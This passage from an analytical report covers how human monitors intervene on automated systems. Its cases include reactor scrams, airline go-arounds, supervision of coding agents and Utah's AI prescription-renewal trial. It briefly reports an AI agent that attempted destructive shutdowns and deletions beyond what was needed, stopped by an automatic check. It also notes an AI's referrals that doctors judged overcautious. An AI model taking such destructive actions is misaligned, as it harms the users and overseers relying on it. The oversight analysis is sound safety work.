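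GAO also cites the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The case does not show that the bonuses caused this fear.

Little research had measured how safety incentives affect injury reporting. GAO reviewed 26 studies of workplace safety published between 2001 and 2011. Six evaluated incentive schemes, and only two of the six examined reporting. One surveyed nurses and found that rewards for low injury counts had no effect on how often people reported injuries. The other studied rewards for safe behaviour and also found no effect on reporting. Both relied on what workers remembered or believed about reporting, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Researchers rarely have access to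 workers' medical records, which would reveal unreported injuries.

Three of the other studies found that schemes reduced injury rates, but they did not measure how much of the reduction came from changes in reporting. For example, a hypothetical factory has 100 injuries a year, ten of them serious. Workers report all the serious injuries and 60 of the 90 minor ones, so the official total is 70. Managers then introduce a bonus, and the total falls to 40 the following year. Serious injuries should have fallen to about six if work has become safer across the board, but should still be about ten if workers are hiding minor injuries.

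Even for this comparison, researchers would have to combine the records of many factories, because a factory that expects ten serious injuries a year will have six or fewer about 13% of the time by chance. One of the three studies found that rewards for safe behaviour reduced the recorded injury rate, while rewards for low injury counts had no effect on it. This suggests that rewards for low counts didn't make many workers hide their injuries, since hiding them should have lowered the recorded rate.

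Other consequences of reporting an injury may deter workers more than losing a bonus. More than half of manufacturers tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident, and GAO found one study suggesting that such tests discourage people from reporting minor injuries that are easy to hide. Even workers who expect to pass may not want to take a test. Similarly, a safety driver may be reluctant to take over if each takeover means filling in a form and watching the video with an engineer.

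Pressure from outside the company may also encourage employers to reward low injury counts. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose potential customers asked for their injury rates had such rewards, compared with 13% of those whose potential customers didn't ask. Publishing disengagement rates raises a similar concern. But large manufacturers were nearly four times as likely as small ones to have these rewards, and customers may ask large companies for injury rates more often, so company size could explain some of the difference.

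GAO concluded that how an employer manages safety overall influences reporting more than any single scheme does. Three of four studies on safety culture and reporting found that workers were more likely to report injuries or accidents where the culture was good. This finding is partly circular, because researchers count being able to report problems without fear as part of a good safety culture.

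The US workplace safety regulator acted before the research was conclusive. In June 2011, it barred rewards for low injury counts at workplaces in a programme that exempts employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. This was a reasonable precaution, because the regulator uses injury records to choose which workplaces to inspect, and false counts would mislead it. But GAO's review does not establish that the rewards cause workers to hide injuries.

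Stronger evidence would still apply only partly to monitors. A worker deciding whether to report a sprain has already been hurt and may have hours to think about the bonus, while a safety driver has a second or so to decide whether to prevent an injury to someone else. Research on injury reporting is probably a better guide to which takeovers drivers will record than to when they will take over.

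### Counting reactor shutdowns

Nuclear plant operators make a decision that is closer to a monitor's. They watch a system that mostly runs itself, and they can stop it with a scram, a rapid shutdown of the reactor. The plant's protection system also does this automatically when conditions cross set limits. An operator who sees trouble developing can scram the reactor before conditions reach those limits or wait to see whether the plant recovers.

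In April 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a new oversight system based partly on performance indicators. One was the number of unplanned scrams (rapid shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, roughly a year's operation. The NRC compared each plant's figure with set thresholds. Because manual scrams counted as well as automatic ones, an operator who scrammed a reactor as a precaution made the plant's figure worse.

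According to NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), some industry representatives warned that this could send operators and their managers the wrong message. An operator might delay a manual scram when one was needed. The industry proposed counting unplanned shutdowns instead of scrams. A shutdown would count if it was a response to abnormal conditions and took no more than 15 minutes, whatever method the operator used.

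The new definition still included manual shutdowns. Its apparent advantage was that an operator would gain nothing by stopping the reactor quickly in some other way instead of using a scram. But the operator could still improve the figure by not shutting down at all, or perhaps by taking 16 minutes to shut down.

The NRC tried the alternative definition at 13 plants for six months from October 2000. NRC (2002) reported that the plants recorded the same eight scrams under both definitions. Its staff then checked the alternative against all 92 scrams the industry had reported in 2000, and found that it would probably have missed 13. A simple clarification would have covered six of these, but nobody could find a simple and effective wording for the other seven. The NRC concluded that the alternative didn't resolve the concern about operators and would probably make unintended consequences more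 likely, and it kept the original count.

The trial could not have shown whether the original count deterred operators from a scram, because the NRC kept assessing the 13 plants by that count throughout, which gave operators the same reason to avoid one as before. The trial tested whether two definitions captured the same events, and its sample of eight events was small.

Nobody in this exchange cited a case of an operator delaying a scram to protect the plant's count. The people who raised the concern knew how plants work, but their companies would have benefited from a more lenient count. The NRC had an interest in a complete record of the events that can lead to accidents. Its decision to keep the count doesn't mean it had disproved the concern.

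Reactor operators are probably less deterred from stopping than test-car operators. If a reactor operator waits and the plant gets worse, the protection system will usually scram the reactor anyway, and that scram also counts, so waiting improves the plant's scram figure only if the plant recovers. The automatic system also limits the harm if the operator guesses wrong, but the software in Uber's test car left emergency braking largely to the operator.

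Excluding manual scrams from the count would have created a different problem, because an operator who expected an automatic scram could have kept the event out of the figures by pressing the button a moment earlier. Acting early is usually good for safety, but the regulator would then have missed some of the most serious events.

A better test would have compared the share of scrams that operators started by hand before and after the NRC introduced its indicator. If counting scrams made operators wait, that share should have fallen. With fewer than 100 scrams a year across the industry, only a large change would have been distinguishable from chance.

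NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2025) still includes the original count, unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours. A related indicator, for scrams in which the plant also lost its normal means of removing heat, was harder to define. During the trial, the 13 plants reported two such events under a revised definition and none under the existing one, although both events should have counted. A measure of scrams with complications later replaced this indicator. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, reports that plants ask for clarification of that measure more often than of any other indicator (NEI, 2026).

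### Landings that pilots should abandon

Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast, too high or not yet set up to land. They then climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Airlines usually check for stability at a set height, such as 1,000 or 500 feet above the ground. Aircraft record their speed, height and position, so an airline can count how often its rules required a go-around and how often pilots made one. California's disengagement reports never had an equivalent count of when a takeover was needed, because companies reported only the takeovers that happened.

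Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, report that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots abandon only about 3% of those and go around. In 1,000 approaches, 35 to 40 would be unstable and pilots would go around from about one. A later US analysis, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022), also found a rate of 3%, using records from 2015 to 2018. Pilots went around from only 16% of even the egregiously unstable approaches.

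Not all of these landings were mistakes. Flight crews told Blajev and Curtis's project that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. The rules also treat a slightly fast approach to a long, dry runway the same as a much riskier approach. Blajev and Curtis accept that some go-arounds would increase the risk and recommend changing the criteria.

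To find out why pilots continue unstable approaches, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots worldwide. Some had recently experienced both a go-around and a landing from an unstable approach. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one or the other, so that the two groups would be similar. The pilots then rated, on a scale of 1 to 4, how strongly various factors had influenced their decision.

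| Influence on the decision | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Instability of the aircraft | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Experience | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Crew coordination | 1.87 | 2.10 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession to land | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Commercial pressure to land, such as passengers' connections | 1.43 | 1.60 |
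| Company pressure to land | 1.27 | 1.25 |

Pilots who landed and pilots who went around gave company pressure almost the same rating, the lowest in the table. Those who landed rated peer and commercial pressure higher than those who went around did, but still rated both below their own experience. The groups differed most in how dangerous the situation had seemed. On a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable the instability was, pilots who went around rated it 4.20 and pilots who landed rated it 2.36.

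This looks more like over-trust than deterrence, since most of the pilots who landed had not seen a serious danger and then held back from acting. They may also have been right to land, because the go-arounds that pilots described more often involved a wet or icy runway, wind shear or poor visibility, and so may have been riskier to begin with. Random assignment made the pilots comparable, but not the approaches they described. Because pilots gave their ratings after the event, those who had landed safely may have remembered the danger as smaller than it seemed at the time.

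Many pilots also disagreed with the rules. They thought an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent down to about 500 feet. Yet those who described landing from an unstable approach tended to agree afterwards that they should not have landed, averaging 4.15 out of 6. Pilots who described a go-around averaged only 1.43 on the corresponding statement about their own decision.

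A lack of confidence in flying a go-around explains little of the difference, because the two groups rated their ability to perform one almost equally, at 5.29 and 5.34 out of 6.

Habit is a more likely explanation, because most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority warned of an unacceptable rise in unstable approaches that pilots continue to a landing. The authority calculated that continuing makes an adverse event, such as a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. It called the practice "insidious" because crews and airlines can mistake a good outcome for proof that they had enough margin.

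A pilot would learn the danger of continuing an unstable approach slowly from experience. Suppose one stable approach in 10,000 leads to an adverse event, and one unstable approach in 100. A pilot who makes 400 landings a year, 3.5% of them from unstable approaches, has 14 unstable approaches a year. If the pilot continues every time, an adverse event should happen about once in seven years. In the meantime, the pilot will land safely from nearly 100 unstable approaches, which makes continuing seem fine. A safety driver who lets small drifts continue learns the same lesson, and learns it faster if the car drifts every day.

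Prompts from colleagues may also make pilots more likely to go around. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone urging the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. But a go-around usually begins when somebody calls for one, so a large difference would appear even if the prompts only stated what both pilots had already decided.

Managers did little to counter these habits. Blajev and Curtis surveyed 128 managers. Those who gave an estimate thought, on average, that pilots at their own airline went around from 34% of unstable approaches. Many airlines set their monitoring software to report an approach only if it broke two or more of the stability criteria, although their rules required a go-around for one. Pilots could reasonably conclude that nobody minded if they continued an unstable approach. The survey had a low response rate, but the managers who did not respond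 were probably no better informed.

### What no-fault policies achieve

Many in aviation recommend a no-fault intervention policy, under which an airline never penalises a pilot for going around. In the AIN article, the columnist Stuart Lau argues that pilots need such a policy, along with unambiguous procedures. The policy is sensible because a pilot who expected a reprimand for each go-around would have a reason to land.

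But few pilots expect to be reprimanded for going around. In the four groups that Blajev and Curtis compared, between 3% and 7% said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while between 43% and 50% said it did so for unstable approaches. Pilots in every group also expected the company to support a decision to go around. The formal penalties therefore already favoured going around, yet pilots still landed from about 97% of unstable approaches. Removing the penalty for a go-around is not enough to make pilots fly one.

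The survey can't show that penalties make no difference. The most useful comparison is between pilots who had recently experienced only go-arounds and those who had recently experienced only unstable landings. If reprimands deterred go-arounds, reprimands should have been more common at the second group's airlines. In the first group, 3% of pilots reported reprimands, compared with 4% in the second. That was roughly 20 pilots in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Go-arounds might also have been even rarer without a no-fault policy. To find out, researchers would need an airline that introduced or dropped such a policy while changing little else.

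Air Canada's reform shows how hard it is to find such a case. According to its slide presentation *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, the airline kept its goal of a stable approach by 500 feet but added a lower limit of 200 feet. A crew that was unstable at 500 feet could now continue if it corrected the problem in time. The airline also introduced calls between the pilots, some of which they had to repeat until they resolved the problem.

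The airline's measure of unstable approaches continued to a landing then fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36. The slides describe this as a 74% reduction, but the figures work out to 67%. Some of the fall may reflect the lower limit, because an approach that becomes stable by 300 feet may no longer count as unstable. But the rate of aircraft flying well above the proper path between 1,000 and 200 feet also fell, from 1.65 to 0.37. That rate doesn't depend on the new limit, so pilots seem to have flown better approaches. The airline introduced the changes as the COVID-19 pandemic was developing, so emptier skies and fewer late instructions from air traffic control could have helped. Alongside the new limit, the slides describe psychology-based procedures meant to get pilots to follow the go-around rules more often, but the slides don't mention any change in penalties.

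A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis's project privately that their pilots go around from nearly all unstable approaches. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that compliance varied more by airline than by any other factor it examined. An airline can therefore change how readily its pilots intervene, but the team could not tell whether training, culture or something else explained the differences. It called for more research. Its follow-up plan, *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), asked US airlines to review by the end of 2024 how their policies encourage or discourage go-arounds.

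## Field trials of AI agents

A programmer working with an AI agent may have to decide hundreds of times a day whether to let it run a command, while an airline pilot may face an unstable approach about once a month. Companies also learn how agents behave by releasing them to customers, so the person monitoring an agent often bought it to save time.

### How people oversee agents

A person can oversee an AI agent by approving each action, by watching the agent and interrupting it, or by reviewing its work afterwards. Under the first method, the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and waits for approval. This was the default in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that requiring approval kept users safe but led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention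 to what they approve.

Someone who watches an AI agent and interrupts it does much the same job as a safety driver. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards takes the least attention, but the reviewer can only repair errors, not prevent them. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished code changes in the morning.

The same methods work for other agents. A company whose agent answers customers can have staff approve each reply, follow conversations as they happen or read a sample of them later. Someone whose agent uses a computer to shop can approve each purchase, watch the screen or check the receipts.

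Software can also do some of the checking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second AI program reviews the agent's actions and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic set these limits in advance, as in a clinical trial's stopping rule, but they restrict the agent instead of ending its work.

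### Scores that count human involvement as failure

One common measure of an agent's progress is how long it works before stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest runs in Claude Code grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months. Only about one run in a thousand lasted that long. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki.

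A run can end when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts, so its length depends on the user as well as the software. The longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have been giving the agent more freedom. Run length is also a flawed score because an agent that stops to ask a sensible question scores worse than one that guesses.

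Run length is also easy to confuse with task difficulty. The figure of about five hours published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent runs.

Other scores count interventions per task. In Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals, for example, the company reports how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor to review a renewal.

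Companies often measure customer service by the containment rate, the share of contacts closed without a member of staff. Suppose 100 customers contact a company. The AI agent solves the problem for 60, another 15 give up, and 25 reach a member of staff. The containment rate is 75%, because the 15 who gave up count as successes. If the company then makes it harder to reach a person and ten more customers give up, the rate rises to 85%, although the agent hasn't solved any more problems. Here customers intervene by asking for a person, and the company can discourage them from doing so without instructing its staff.

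### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic suspects that many users approve individual commands by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users do object when they have something substantial to consider, although some may reject a plan just to change a detail.

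Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused six commands that the automatic check had missed. Requiring a person's approval as well would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Laboratory studies of vigilance and rare targets would predict a decline like this.

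The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check its default. Its data from real use also favored the automatic check. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

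Frequent requests can also drive people to turn off the checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests disabled, and 62% of users had at some point either disabled them or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic check because fatigue from permission requests was pushing its engineers to bypass them entirely. The 97% approval rate excludes commands that ran without a request.

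These users wanted to get on with their work, and reading each command carefully took time. An employer could add to the time pressure without telling anyone to stop checking. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes than others, so a programmer who reads every command might look slow next to colleagues who don't. That would discourage careful checking, though the figure doesn't show that this has happened.

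### Why experienced users approve and interrupt more

Anthropic's autonomy study found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

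The two trends are compatible because the users changed how they supervised. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and so rarely needs to interrupt, but someone who has turned off approval requests can stop a bad action only by interrupting. Suppose an agent goes wrong in ten turns out of 100, and two users each catch every mistake. The user who approves each action refuses ten requests and never interrupts, while the user who lets the agent run interrupts ten times.

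The change in method probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose users interrupt a fixed share of turns, *a*, when the agent approves its own actions and another fixed share, *b*, when it doesn't. If sessions contain similar numbers of turns, the figures for new and experienced users give

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 5% and 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 9%.

The solution is *a* = 21% and *b* = 1%. If the change in method accounted for the whole difference, people would have to interrupt about 20 times as often when they had turned off the requests. That is possible, but it is more likely that experienced users also attempt harder tasks or recognise mistakes sooner. The experienced group may also have been different from the start, because people who find the agent useful are more likely to keep using it.

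The number of approvals is a poor measure of how much oversight an agent gets. An attentive user who has turned off approval requests gives none, while a user who clicks "approve" without reading gives the most. Interruptions are more informative because a person has to notice something before interrupting. But their number, like miles per disengagement, depends on the tasks and the person watching as well as on the software.

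### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state waived some of its licensing rules to allow this. The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

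The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

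Other accounts describe the stages differently. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, not the first 250 patients. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so this could mean more than 2,000 advance reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the second stage checks 10% of cases, which would be far weaker than the full review in the agreement.

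A fixed number of reviews can provide only limited assurance. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would still allow for an error rate as high as 1.2%, and 1,000 more like them would lower that limit to about 0.24%. The agreement lists measures such as the AI's approval rate and doctors' agreement with it, but sets no pass marks for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next stage.

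A similar Utah trial, which tests the company Legion's system for renewing psychiatric prescriptions, does have pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If doctors would disagree with 3% of a system's decisions, it has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the second.

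### What the results show

The state published Doctronic's first five months of results in May. The figures below convert the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* to counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as lab results | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
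| Refer to a doctor | Considered the referral overcautious | 87 |

Doctors therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement, which matches this higher figure. Because second doctors reviewed only cases where the first had objected, their reviews could only raise the agreement rate. If they had also reviewed the other renewals and objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have supported only 83% of all renewals. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard that Legion has to reach.

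Doctors also disagree with one another, so some disagreement with an AI is normal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the risks in disputed cases were generally mild. After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

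Later figures are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays data that journalists obtained from the state and that the radio station KUER published in October. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. If the AI completed all 13, they made up at least 2.2% of its completed renewals.

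Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's recommendations, and the company benefits when they agree with them. It charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with a doctor, so paying a doctor to check every renewal would be hard to sustain. Each objection could also delay the stage at which the checks become rare. The doctors still objected to 9% of the recommended renewals, but an outsider can't tell whether they would have objected more often if they had worked for someone else. The state has started an independent review, which, according to Nonalgorithmic, relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

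The agreement may also reduce what a doctor stands to lose by missing an error. Utah's licensing agency promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided they do not deal directly with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the promise may not cover a careless reviewer. In the threshold model, though, any reduction in this potential loss makes a doctor less ready to intervene.

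### Agreement and safety

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial in April. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, a reason that will no longer apply once the first stage ends. ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the reviews were continuing in July, but that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

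The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself show that the system is safe, and warns that doctors may trust the system's recommendations too much. Reviewers depend on information the AI has gathered, so they may miss what it missed. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who make a related point about the AI's own referrals: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

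Even well-informed doctors can agree on something harmful. Doctronic's original drug list includes flecainide, one of the drugs that increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors still prescribe it to some patients. Before that trial, many would have agreed on renewing it for heart attack survivors, and an AI that copied them would have had a high agreement rate. The state has since removed one drug from Doctronic's list but doesn't name the drug in its slides.

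In every 1,000 requests, the AI made 87 referrals that doctors considered overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the state said it welcomed the caution and was not in a hurry to reduce it. Tuning the AI to approve more would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would question. It would also weaken the earlier evidence, because the first 250 patients would have tested a more cautious system. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned that companies may be able to change an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received.

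Monthly sampling will catch few individual mistakes. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals in a month and makes ten errors. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one error, and misses more than nine on average. The sample can still reveal a large rise in the error rate, especially over several months, but it does little for the patients whose renewals nobody checks. Pharmacists can catch some of these errors, because Doctronic must label AI renewals and pharmacists can send any of them to a doctor. If the company came to treat few pharmacist referrals as a success, it would have a reason to discourage referrals.

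Utah is expanding the approach before this trial has shown whether it works. In October it signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other companies to test more healthcare tools (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

### How agents differ from test cars

Unlike a collision, many of an agent's mistakes can be undone. A user can usually restore an overwritten temporary file, for example. Suppose a needless interruption wastes one minute and undoing a mistake takes nine. By the threshold formula, the user should interrupt only if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If the mistake would delete customer records that take 999 minutes to rebuild, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The same chance of a mistake can therefore be acceptable for one command and far too high for the next, so a single target for interventions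 per task makes little sense. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

One person can run many agents at once. If each agent asks for approval every two minutes and a careful check takes 30 seconds, four agents take up all of the person's time. With a fifth, the person has to check less carefully or leave some agents waiting. A single command can also do large-scale damage. At Anthropic, one agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of running software and prepared deletions that would have halted AI training on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

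A safety driver works for the company running the trial, but an agent's overseer may be its customer. Customers usually have no manager at the developer who could reprimand them, and programmers who could lose their own files have a strong reason to be careful. But customers may not know enough to recognise a mistake. A patient in Utah can ask for a doctor's review at any point, but must first suspect a problem that the AI has missed, and asking may delay a medicine the patient wants. If few patients ask, it could be because the prescription renewals are safe or because patients can't tell when they aren't.

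## Designing intervention rules and metrics

Losing data, worsening a published score and getting into trouble can each discourage a monitor from intervening, so an effective policy needs several parts, such as written takeover conditions, a no-fault intervention policy, a safety authority outside the test programme, and a rule that engineers study dangerous errors away from public roads. Some evidence supports each part, but no published study appears to have tested them together.

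### Takeover conditions written in advance

Before a trial starts, the company can list the situations in which a monitor must take over, regardless of what the engineers hope to see. This counters requests to delay taking over, like those that test drivers in China and at Tesla described. If the rules require a takeover whenever the car crosses a lane line, the driver doesn't have to weigh the engineers' curiosity against the danger, and can cite the rule if anyone complains.

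A useful condition for intervening leaves the monitor enough time to act. Suppose a car approaches a stopped van at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, and its software normally brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared. At that rate, it must start braking about 45 metres from the van to stop in time. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, needs only about 26.5 metres. A rule that the driver must take over if the car hasn't begun to slow by 45 metres therefore leaves about 1.4 seconds to spare. The engineers lose data only from runs in which the software would have braked late or not at all.

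Drivers can't judge 45 metres exactly, so they would need to practise on a track until they recognised a late start. A warning tone would be of limited help, because the software can't sound it for a van it hasn't detected.

Clinical researchers have long written their stopping rules in advance, but airlines' experience shows that people may not follow such rules. Pilots abandon only about 3% of the unstable approaches that their airlines' rules require them to abandon, and few managers check compliance. Drivers monitoring an AI might also treat a written list of conditions for taking over as complete and let an unlisted danger continue. The list should therefore be a minimum, with drivers free to take over at any other time.

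The main drawback is more needless interventions, and engineers can't quickly gather enough data to justify relaxing a condition. If they replay 100 takeovers in simulation and none ends in a collision, the chance of harm in each could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/*n* rule. To show that the chance is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 harmless replays.

### A no-fault intervention policy

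A no-fault policy addresses the monitor's fear of getting into trouble. It has to cover informal penalties as well as formal reprimands, because a company can also punish drivers through bonuses, shifts, contract renewals or repeated questioning. It should also cover failed takeovers, unlike the rules at some Chinese companies, which protected drivers from blame only if they had not intervened.

Feedback can discourage monitors from intervening even when nobody means it as criticism. In experiments with rare targets, people became less willing to report a target when they learned the result of every decision. Reviewers could therefore send each replay to the engineers immediately but give monitors the results in batches, alongside cases in which a takeover prevented a collision.

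The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends a briefing with engineers after each trip in its *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). The briefing's topics include system faults, unplanned interventions and whether the trip met its test objectives. A driver whose takeovers kept the trip from meeting those objectives may have to explain them to the people who wanted the data. Discussing safety and test results in separate conversations would take little extra effort.

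A no-fault policy needs support from training and review. Experiments with payoffs suggest that removing a penalty should make monitors more willing to act, but most pilots still landed from unstable approaches even though few expected a reprimand for abandoning a landing.

The policy protects only the decision to intervene. A company can teach a driver to brake more smoothly without questioning the decision to brake, and can still discipline a driver for using a phone. Punishing attentive drivers for late takeovers should encourage earlier action, but it also gives them a reason to hide lapses that the company needs to know about, so retraining at full pay is probably the better response. Some drivers will take over so often that they produce little usable data. If the company moves them to other work, it should not cut their pay, because their colleagues would notice and might become reluctant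 to intervene.

### A safety authority outside the test programme

Managers who need test miles for a launch or a funding round shouldn't also decide whether a driver took over too soon. A separate safety authority can set the conditions for takeover, review recordings, handle discipline and suspend testing. Its head should report to the board or chief executive, not to anyone whose targets depend on the trial's progress.

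Data monitoring committees are the closest model for independent monitoring. Uber also set up a separate safety department after the Tempe crash. Neither example shows that independence makes monitors intervene earlier. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that a separate team review unusual new cases, but that team could still report to the head of testing.

Independence requires extra salaries and time, and it can leave the safety authority with less expertise, because the people who understand the software best usually work in the test programme. The authority is also not fully independent, since the company still pays it. Recording each time executives overrule its advice would at least let an investigator see the pressure on it.

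### Studying dangerous errors elsewhere

Monitors may hold back from intervening because engineers want to see how an error develops. A company can remove much of this conflict by recreating the situation on a closed track or in simulation, as Waymo does with staged encounters. The UK government's *Code of Practice* says companies should complete virtual and track tests before they use public roads. It adds that public trials "should not be relied upon to provide the full range of scenarios".

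Another option is silent running, in which a person drives while the software receives live sensor data and records what it would have done. The software does not control the car, so nobody has to take over. If the driver brakes for a cyclist and the software would have kept going, the engineers have found a fault without putting the cyclist at extra risk.

Silent running is much less useful for studying recoveries. The human driver keeps returning the car to a good position, so the software's small errors never build up. If the software would have turned left but the driver turns right, the recording soon stops showing what the software would have faced. A track test can show the whole recovery, but it costs more and uses dummies that don't react as people would.

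Some dangers will still appear first on public roads. When one does, the monitor should take over at once. Engineers can then use the log to recreate the beginning of the encounter on a track, which is less realistic but doesn't involve bystanders.

### What to count instead of interventions

These parts of the policy won't last if the company keeps judging its trial by miles per intervention. In the example of two drivers who each met 20 worrying situations, the cautious driver took over in all 20 and the tolerant driver in five, so the tolerant driver scored four times better. If all 20 situations had met a written takeover condition and the company had instead measured the share of required takeovers each driver made, the cautious driver would have scored 100% and the tolerant driver 25%.

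No measure is proof against manipulation, but the following are harder to improve by asking monitors to wait.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Late and missed interventions found on review | Monitors who don't step in when they should | Review little footage, or define "late" generously |
| Monitors' responses to staged faults | Slow reactions or reluctance to act | Use easy faults, warn monitors, or repeat the test until they pass |
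| Harm caused by testing | Danger to monitors and the public | Choose easy roads, or reclassify minor incidents |
| Simulated outcomes of takeovers | How the software would have performed alone | Adjust the simulator, or ignore very near misses |

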